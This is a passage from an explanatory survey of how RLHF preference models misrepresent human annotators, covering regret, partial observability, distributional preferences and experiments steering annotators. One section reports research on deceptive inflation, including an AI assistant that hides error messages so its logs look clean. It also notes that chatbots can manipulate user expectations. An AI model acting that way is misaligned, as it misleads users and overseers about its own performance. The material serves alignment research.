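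In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, two people wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one of them believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward from both. But even on this small grid, it needed about 15,000 comparisons per person to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger expectations about the future slowed learning further, because they influenced the choices more. Comparing only segments that ended in the same square sped up learning.

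Marklund and Van Roy also worked out when each learner is guaranteed to find a suitable reward, given unlimited data and accurate knowledge of how actions work:

| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By regret, with incorrect beliefs | No | No | No |
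| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in this table. It includes partial return as the special case in which people expect no future reward. It fails when people judge by regret using incorrect beliefs, because those beliefs then affect the score of every action, not just the value of the end state.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) later adopted the model to represent choices that depend on anticipated as well as received rewards. Its fit to human choices is less clear. Knox's delivery volunteers fell about halfway between regret, which corrects fully for where a segment starts, and bootstrapped return, which does not correct for it. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the start state. They did not test their model on people, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave it to future work.

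### People who see only part of what happened

Bootstrapped return allows for mistakes about the future but assumes that people can see what has already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the user takes a clean log as a good sign, they will prefer a failed installation with hidden errors to one with visible errors.

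A standard learner attributes the approval to what the assistant actually did, so it learns how good the behaviour looks, and the trained system is rewarded for looking good. Lang and colleagues describe two harmful results. In deceptive inflation, the system makes people overestimate its performance. In overjustification, it performs worse in order to correct people's underestimate of its performance, for example by producing long logs that the user doesn't want. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a system that performs suboptimally because the learner misread the approval in this way must show at least one of these behaviours.

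Their fix gives the learner a table of the probabilities that the person assigns to each possible history after each observation. The learner then assumes that people compare the average returns of the histories they consider possible. Even with a perfect table, the learner may not be able to determine the true returns from the person's choices. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant used the hiding command, and the user considers both equally likely. Returns of 5 in both cases then explain the user's choices exactly as well as returns of 9 with the command and 1 without it. Under the second pair, the assistant should use the command.

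Lang and colleagues compared the two learners in four small simulated cases, giving both the exact choice probabilities. The standard learner never led to the best policy, while the learner with the table of beliefs did in three cases. In one of these three, the choices fit more than one return function, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also constructed a case in which a return function that fits the choices leads to worse behaviour than the standard learner would.

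If the choices leave no such ambiguity, a small error in the table of beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. Skalse and Abate's pessimistic theorems about mistaken beliefs don't contradict this, because they cover cases where very different reward functions explain the same behaviour. But in practice, nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible history of a complex system.

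*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces histories with features. It assumes that people value a few properties of behaviour and form a belief about how strongly each is present. For example, the features might be "software installed" and "errors hidden". After reading one log, the user believes that the software is installed and no errors are hidden, and rates the run 5. After reading another, the user believes that the software is installed but half suspects hidden errors, and rates the run 3. If half suspecting hidden errors lowers the rating by 2, being certain of them lowers it by 4. A run that installs the software and hides errors is therefore worth 1, even if the user noticed no errors and rated it 5.

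The calculation works only because one log made the user suspect hidden errors. If the user never suspected them, no rating would show how bad the user considers them. Lang and Forré prove that ratings determine the value of all behaviour if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of the combinations people believe occurred.

The learner still has to know the person's features and beliefs. A model with the single feature "goodness" would always fit, but specifying how much goodness each run contains would require already knowing the answer. But Lang and Forré prove that an approximate model is enough if a linear translation converts its features into the person's and matches the person's beliefs, and if ratings determine the value of all behaviour under the approximate model. They propose finding such features inside a large pretrained model. Their paper contains no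 experiments, and its main theory assumes that people give exact numerical ratings.

### Replacing the single score

The corrections described so far treat the data as coming from one person. When annotators disagree because of differences the data does not record, a Bradley–Terry learner ranks options by Borda count, and its scores do not show the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the Borda count result and proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single score.

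A distributional model can fit data that a single score per option can't. In the earlier example, 60% of people rank three options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The model can give B and C fixed scores, with B's higher, and give A a score that is above both with 60% probability and below both otherwise. It then reproduces all three choice rates exactly.

The wide range for A suggests lasting disagreement about it, though wavering or carelessness can also produce a wide range. A cautious designer could judge options by the low end of their ranges, which favours B. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that judging answers this way on HH-RLHF made reward models less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them. But comparisons still do not show how far apart A's two possible scores are, so they do not determine its average.

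General preference models drop scores. They learn the probability that people prefer one answer to another directly from the pair, so they can represent cycles. Without a score to maximise, developers need another goal. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes Nash learning from human feedback, a method that Munos and colleagues proposed. Its goal is a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other policy.

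If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time, this policy picks each option a third of the time and wins half of its comparisons against any fixed option. In the 60–40 example, the policy always picks A, because a majority prefers A to either alternative. Unlike the Bradley–Terry ranking, the policy does not depend on how often people compared each pair, once the choice rate for every pair is known. But removing the single score also replaces the Borda count with majority rule, which may not be fairer to the 40% who rank A last.

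Finding the solution is harder than maximising a score, because the system in effect plays a game against its alternatives. The survey reports that a newer algorithm, EGPO, provably converges to it. A more basic limitation is that a general preference model describes people's choices without explaining them. If annotators favour long answers without valuing length, the model will learn that pattern accurately and the trained system will write long answers.

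### Learning the rule from the choices

All these models rely on researchers to guess how people choose. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that choices alone cannot separate the reward function from the rule people use to choose, so even a flexible learner cannot infer both from choice data.

Let $p$ be a rule that turns a reward function $R$ into choices, and let $p'$ be the perverse rule that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $p'(R) = p(-R)$. Then

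$$p'(-R) = p(R)$$

A person who wants $R$ and tends to pick the option they like more makes the same choices as one who wants $-R$ and tends to pick the option they like less. Suppose people pick A over B 88% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, A's reward is 2 higher than B's. But if people tend to pick what they like less, A's reward could be 2 lower. A system trained under the second assumption would avoid A, and no further choices between options could show that it was wrong.

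Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the sensible explanation to the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Adding two minus signs to a program for the sensible explanation turns it into a program for the perverse one, so their lengths are almost equal.

Two other explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing, and the rule just lists what they do in each situation. In the other, the person is a perfect maximiser who wants to do exactly what they did. Every successful explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these two contain little else. An explanation with real goals and realistic biases will probably be longer, so a learner that selects simple explanations would tend to reject it. Skalse and Abate summarise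 the result by saying that such a learner always has degenerate solutions available.

The argument leaves room for choices to reveal something about what people want, but the learner needs an assumption that it did not get from the choices. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that the weakest useful assumption is that people choose the segment they prefer more than half the time. This rules out a person who usually chooses the segment they like less, but it can be wrong for some kinds of choice, such as those where length misleads annotators.

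Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested in 2019 whether a learner could discover people's biases with the help of extra assumptions. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, and trained a neural network to imitate how these simulated people planned. Both versions of their method assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The first version also assumed that the learner knew the person's reward function in some tasks, so it could learn the bias there and apply what it learned to the others. The second version instead assumed that the person was close to optimal, so the network first learned to plan well and then adjusted to the person's behaviour.

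Both assumptions exclude the perverse explanation, and learning the bias sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The researchers recommended combining data with existing knowledge of human biases. Skalse and Abate likewise report significant practical difficulties with the approach.

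Knox's delivery experiment provides the kind of data that the first version needs, because the researchers taught volunteers a known reward function. A rule learned from such an experiment would help elsewhere only if people chose the same way when judging by their own values. Lang and Forré propose taking the missing information from a pretrained model instead, which relies on the assumption that the model represents people's beliefs well enough.

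### Why some gap remains

Skalse and Abate argue that outside very narrow tasks, no model of human behaviour will be completely accurate. A full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that people differ from one another and that many influences on their choices are hard to model.

A model that combined these corrections could still misrepresent the annotator. An annotator might see only part of a conversation, judge it by regret, hold mistaken beliefs about how it will continue, and remember mainly one striking answer. The model would have to infer all of this from the same choices, and different combinations could explain those choices equally well. Lang and colleagues also give an example in which no model of the annotator leads to a good outcome under standard RLHF.

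A more accurate model can still be useful, since Hong and colleagues found that smaller modelling errors usually led to smaller reward errors. But the results of Knox's flexible model showed that better prediction does not guarantee a better reward.

Even a perfectly accurate model of how people choose might not be the best basis for learning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that designers may want people to follow a different model because it allows simpler algorithms, needs less data or has stronger guarantees.

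## Experiments that change how people express preferences

Designers can also try to narrow the modelling gap by getting people to choose more as the learner assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, which aim to change how a person turns their reward function into choices without changing the reward function itself. In the two-moves example, a person could call the segments equal when asked which has earned more so far, but pick the one that approaches the goal when asked which shows better driving.

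The researchers chose this approach because no preference model matches human preferences exactly, and because a model that people do not naturally follow may be easier to learn from. For example, learning from partial return does not require the repeated planning that learning from regret does.

### Five experiments and two measures

In each of five experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of two groups steered towards a particular preference model. As in Knox's delivery experiment, they taught everyone the reward function and removed people who did not understand the task. Because they knew the reward function, they could measure two effects separately.

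One outcome the researchers measured is conformance, which is how well the target model predicts people's choices. They gave the model the true reward function, fitted only its scale, and compared its loss on the steered group's choices with its loss on the control group's. They also counted how many choices a noise-free version of the model predicted correctly.

The researchers also measured the effect on the learned reward. They hid the true reward function, used the target model to learn one from random parts of each dataset, and counted how often the learned reward led to near-optimal driving. Conformance can improve while the learned reward gets worse, because choices may follow a model closely and still contain too little information about the reward.

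| What changed | Target model | People (steered / control) | Choices predicted without noise (control → steered) | Lower loss than control? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on display | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Score on display | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Worse |
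| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | No | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes, p < 0.05 | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Slightly, p = 0.69 | Better |
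| Question, task with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Slightly, p = 0.88 | Better |
| Question, task with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Slightly, p = 0.41 | Mixed |

The researchers based the verdicts in the last column on their reading of performance graphs, without significance tests. In the four experiments that involved no chance, regret predicted the control group's choices better than partial return did, as it had for Knox's volunteers.

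### Displaying the score

The simplest experiment showed some participants the relevant numbers while they chose between segments. One group saw each segment's partial return, labeled "score". Another saw each segment's regret, labeled "opportunity cost", and the two totals whose difference gives the regret. The control group saw only the segments. All three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers.

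Both displays moved people's choices strongly towards the target model, although about a quarter of the choices still went against its noise-free prediction. Designers could not use this method in practice, because calculating the displayed numbers requires the reward function they are trying to learn. But the experiment shows that people who have learned the same reward function can choose according to either model.

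The groups judged different pairs, so the better reward learned from the partial return group may be partly due to its pairs rather than the display. The group sizes in the table cover only the first round of data collection. A second round, with 25 more people in the partial return group, 22 in the regret group and 8 in the control group, added pairs in which only one segment ended the task early. A partial return learner needs such pairs to determine the constant that other comparisons leave undetermined. These pairs made up 46% of the partial return group's pairs but only 21% of the control group's.

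### Training people to follow a model

The next experiment tested a method that designers could use without knowing the reward function for their real task. It had three groups of 10 people, who each compared 50 pairs. All three groups judged the same 500 pairs, so the researchers could compare the groups' choices pair by pair with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

The training taught people to calculate a score and choose by it. For partial return, this was the "score so far". For regret, it was the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the best total still available from the segment's last square. Both segments in a pair started in the same square, so people did not have to correct for different starting positions, a correction Knox's volunteers had made only halfway.

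Each trained group practised on 18 pairs. People judged the first six without guidance, then studied a worked example and judged six more with feedback. Before the last six, the researchers also told them how not to choose. For example, they told the partial return group not to count the possibility that the van might score more later as a reason to favour a path.

The question also differed between groups. The partial return group answered "which path has the highest score so far?", the regret group "which path has the highest biggest possible final score", and the control group "Which path do you prefer?" So the experiment shows the combined effect of training and a very explicit question. Someone who reports which path has the higher score so far is calculating more than stating a preference.

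Both groups conformed significantly better to their target model than the control group did, but people taught the regret model agreed more with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), their average agreement was 6.3, compared with 4.2 for people taught the partial return model.

### Better conformance with a worse reward

Training people to judge by regret improved the learned reward, but training them to judge by partial return made it worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to the identifiability problem of partial return. They generated segments from random moves, which is more realistic than choosing informative pairs by hand, and only 72 of the 500 pairs contained a segment that ended the task early.

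To test their explanation, the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons to each dataset. In each pair, one segment reached the destination in fewer than three moves and the other did not end the task. They labelled these pairs using the partial return model and the true reward function. The partial return learner then found near-optimal behaviour more often with every dataset and at every dataset size. This supports their explanation, but the added answers were perfectly consistent with partial return, and real people's answers might have helped less.

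Missing pairs explain why the partial return learner did badly, but not why it did worse with trained people than with untrained ones. The two-moves example suggests why. Someone who follows partial return perfectly is indifferent between the two segments, so their answer does not show where the goal is. An untrained person prefers the segment that approaches the goal, and a learner that mistakes this preference for a difference in reward can still produce a system that reaches it. Training people towards partial return removes this helpful mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the same mistake may explain why their partial return learner did well with choices from the regret-trained group, but they have not tested this.

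The paper's conclusion that all the training led to better-aligned rewards is wrong for this group, as its results table shows. Designers who train people to follow partial return also need to collect pairs that make the reward identifiable.

### Training in one task and choosing in another

In practice, designers would have to train people on a task with a known reward function and then ask them about a different task. The third experiment tested whether the training carries over. People had the same training with the delivery van, then learned a new game in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. A normal move carried a penalty of 5 instead of 1, crossing an asteroid field a penalty of 15, and the worst ending a penalty of 100.

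Partial return training carried over to the new game, where the noise-free model predicted 86% of the trained group's choices. Regret training did not improve conformance there. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The regret group reported more difficulty staying focused than the partial return group, averaging 2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale. It also rated its ability to work out the score lower, at 4.6 against 6.0. Both differences were statistically significant, and neither had appeared in the previous experiment.

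The evidence for fatigue is limited, because 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end of the scale. Another explanation is that regret training had less room to change people's choices, since the control group already chose largely by regret. The researchers propose teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation, which may be less tiring.

The reward learned from the regret-trained group was better than the one learned from the control group, even though the training did not improve conformance. The training may have changed the choices in a way that the conformance measures did not capture, or the difference may be due to chance.

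### Changing only the question

Rewording a question is much cheaper than training people. In the fourth experiment, three groups of nine people had the same introduction to the delivery task and judged the same pairs, but each group answered a different question:

- **Control:** "Which path do you prefer?"
- **Partial return:** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- **Regret:** "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

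The researchers chose the last two questions by voting on a shortlist. One rejected question for partial return was "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" This wording more clearly excludes what happens after the path, but nobody has tested whether it works better.

Asking about immediate outcomes made choices conform significantly better to partial return, though the effect was much smaller than that of training. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect on conformance to regret. The paper's summary table shows a slight improvement in accuracy for regret, but the detailed results show a slight fall, from 69.9% to 68.7%. The learned rewards were better than the control group's in both cases.

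### A question that moved people towards another model

In all the earlier experiments, each action had only one possible result, so regret and the change in expected return were the same. The fifth experiment made them differ by adding tunnels to the delivery map. A vehicle that entered a tunnel came out of another one chosen at random. Taking a tunnel was a good decision when the vehicle was far from the destination and a bad one when it was close, but it could turn out well or badly in both cases.

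The regret group again answered the question "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers asked another group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer them towards the change in expected return. They meant this question to draw attention to the rewards in a segment and to where the vehicle ended up.

Neither question significantly improved conformance to its target, but the question about which path to start with significantly improved conformance to regret, which the researchers had not intended. The two models still agree about any pair in which the vehicle stays out of the tunnels, so a question that makes people think more about the rest of the journey could improve the fit of both. This experiment shows that designers cannot rely on their own reading of a question to predict how people will answer it.

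For tasks that involve chance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting several datasets with different questions. Judgements by partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judgements by regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learning algorithm could use both kinds of information if each judgement were labelled with the question the person had answered.

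### How strong the evidence is

The significance tests treat all choices as independent, although each person made about 50 of them. One person's choices tend to resemble each other, so 500 choices from 10 people provide less information than 500 from 500 people. If whether one of a person's choices follows the model had a correlation of 0.1 with whether another does, the 500 choices would be worth about 85 independent ones. The increase in conformance to partial return from 53.7% to 75.5% after training would then still be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.003), but the increase from 54.8% to 65.2% with a reworded question would not be (p ≈ 0.2). The true correlation is unknown, but the evidence for an effect of training is stronger than the evidence for an effect of rewording.

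Exclusions also weaken the random assignment. In the first training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, and then recruited replacements. The longer regret training may have taught people more about the task itself, so the groups may differ in more than the preference model they learned. In the experiment that changed only the question, the researchers removed 33 of 60 people.

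Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider whether their interventions merely taught people the reward function better. If so, they argue, both preference models should have fitted the same group's choices best. Instead, each model best fitted the choices of the group trained to follow it. Better knowledge of the reward function therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it may be part of it, because the partial return model also fitted the regret-trained group's choices better than the control group's.

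All five experiments used small grids and a reward function that the experimenters taught to participants. Participants could calculate a score because every coin and roadblock changed it by a known amount. An annotator who judges a robot's movements or a long conversation by personal values has no such amounts to add up, and a designer who trains that annotator cannot check the answers against a true reward.

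### Tests with language-model raters

For single answers from a language model, partial return and regret usually agree, so steering people from one to the other would achieve little. Changes to the rating process can reduce other errors, such as overlooked details and mistaken beliefs, and developers already make many such changes. Lambert describes contracts in which developers and data suppliers agree on long instructions covering unusual cases, then spend the first weeks calibrating the work. But he calls the design of rating interfaces more an art than a science, because researchers have not studied the effects of small changes well.

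Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, so that designers can discard weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". When ten raters judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was low for pairs in which raters had called one answer slightly better, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs in which raters had called one answer much better.

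Such unstable choices can be consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who picks the better of two answers 80% of the time will make the same choice on two occasions 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Under Bradley–Terry, the 80% rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.4. Discarding weak preferences makes the remaining choices more consistent, but it also removes the comparisons that show how small differences in quality affect people's choices.

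Other changes help raters notice what they are comparing. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested an interface that splits each answer into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two answers. Each of 160 people judged five pairs with this interface and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one. The improvement rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers excluded participants who had reported complete certainty. Judgements took an average of 18 seconds longer with the new interface.

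The study counts agreement with earlier annotators as accuracy, so it could miss errors those annotators shared. It also used only ten pairs of answers and excluded pairs that differed greatly in length, so it can't show whether the interface makes people less likely to favour long answers. Fading some claims also influences what raters consider important. Shi and colleagues say that the interface does not suit judgements of tone, style or coherence.

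Fact-checking gives a clearer measure of accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and labeled by expert raters. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of ordinary raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were more accurate (71.3% versus 60.5%). Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

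The researchers then tested ten kinds of AI assistance for raters. Showing raters only search results and quotations raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led them to rely too much on the AI. As raters improved with practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made raters less accurate.

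*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Giving people smaller subtasks without showing them the model's answers caused less over-reliance, but when the model was right, people given subtasks were about 8 points less accurate than people with no help.

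Both studies used questions with correct answers, so they measure mistakes rather than how people turn values into choices. They still matter for reward learning because when a rater adopts an AI's verdict, a learner that treats the choice as the rater's own will infer the AI's preferences instead of the rater's.

Designers can also change when they ask for feedback. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking after people have seen a simulated outcome. For example, a chatbot recommends a product, the user decides to buy it, and a model simulates whether it meets the user's needs. The user then rates the advice. An immediate rating would depend on what the user expects to happen, and a chatbot can manipulate that expectation. If the simulation is accurate, users who have seen the outcome don't need to predict it. But if chance affects the outcome, users can end up rewarding bad advice that happened to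 work out. Judging advice by the change in expected return has the same problem.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined several of these measures in a large project and trained reward models on the results. Annotators received separate guidelines for each comparison. They had to use a search engine to check facts and an AI model to run code, but they made the final decision themselves. AI models guided by these human judgements then labelled far more pairs, producing a training set of 26 million.

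The resulting reward models led seven benchmarks at release, although Liu and colleagues trained them only with the ordinary Bradley–Terry objective. When they varied parts of the method, they found that the annotation protocol contributed to the result. This suggests that designers can improve learned rewards by collecting better judgements, without changing the preference model. But the benchmarks measure how well a reward model picks the better answer, so they do not show whether the protocol made people's choices follow Bradley–Terry more closely.

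### Whether the method changes what people want

The approach assumes that a person already has a reward function and that the interface does not change it. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this is always true. They cite decades of research showing that people often form a preference while answering. For example, people may choose A over B but score B higher when rating them separately, and they respond differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate". In the team's own small survey, which was not a controlled experiment, about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only by minor changes in wording.

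If a question partly creates the preference it is meant to measure, the person may have had no earlier reward function for the interface to preserve. For example, a question about decision-making could lead someone to value careful decisions more than they otherwise would. The learner would then recover a reward that the designers had helped to create, and this would be hard to notice because the model would fit the person's choices well.

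In the delivery-van experiments, groups that had learned the same reward function chose differently after different training, so training can change choices without changing the reward. People trained to use partial return mostly followed that rule but agreed with it only moderately, which suggests that they kept their own view of which path was better. But the experimenters supplied the reward, so the results do not show that people's own values would stay the same after such training, especially on moral or political questions about which they have no settled opinion.

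Another reply is that no question is neutral. "Which path do you prefer?" led people to choose more by regret than by partial return, so a designer who asks it and assumes partial return will misread the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that feedback always reflects the interface as well as the person's preferences. On this view, designers influence the answers even when they don't mean to, so it is better to choose a question that matches the preference model the algorithm assumes.

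Ghafouri and colleagues accept that variable answers can reflect a real preference, but they object to learning from variation caused by wording or the order of the options. For example, someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may weakly prefer A. Deliberately changing a question relies on people's sensitivity to wording, so designers need some evidence that the change affects only how people express their values.

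To test whether steering changes only how people express their preferences, researchers could steer two similar groups towards different preference models and learn a reward from each group with the matching model. If it does, both rewards should lead to much the same behaviour. A difference would be harder to interpret, because scarce data or an unidentifiable reward could also cause it.

How much steering is acceptable also depends on the annotators' role. Teaching them the designers' standards is part of the job if they are extending the designers' judgement, but it can contaminate the evidence if they are there to provide it. Coyne counts both Anthropic's open-ended instructions for HH-RLHF and DeepMind's practice of asking whether an answer had broken specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice, as examples of the evidence role. DeepMind told raters what to look for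 but left them to judge whether it was there. If annotators have the authority to decide how a system should behave, designers can explain what a question means, but pushing annotators towards a particular answer would take that decision away from them.
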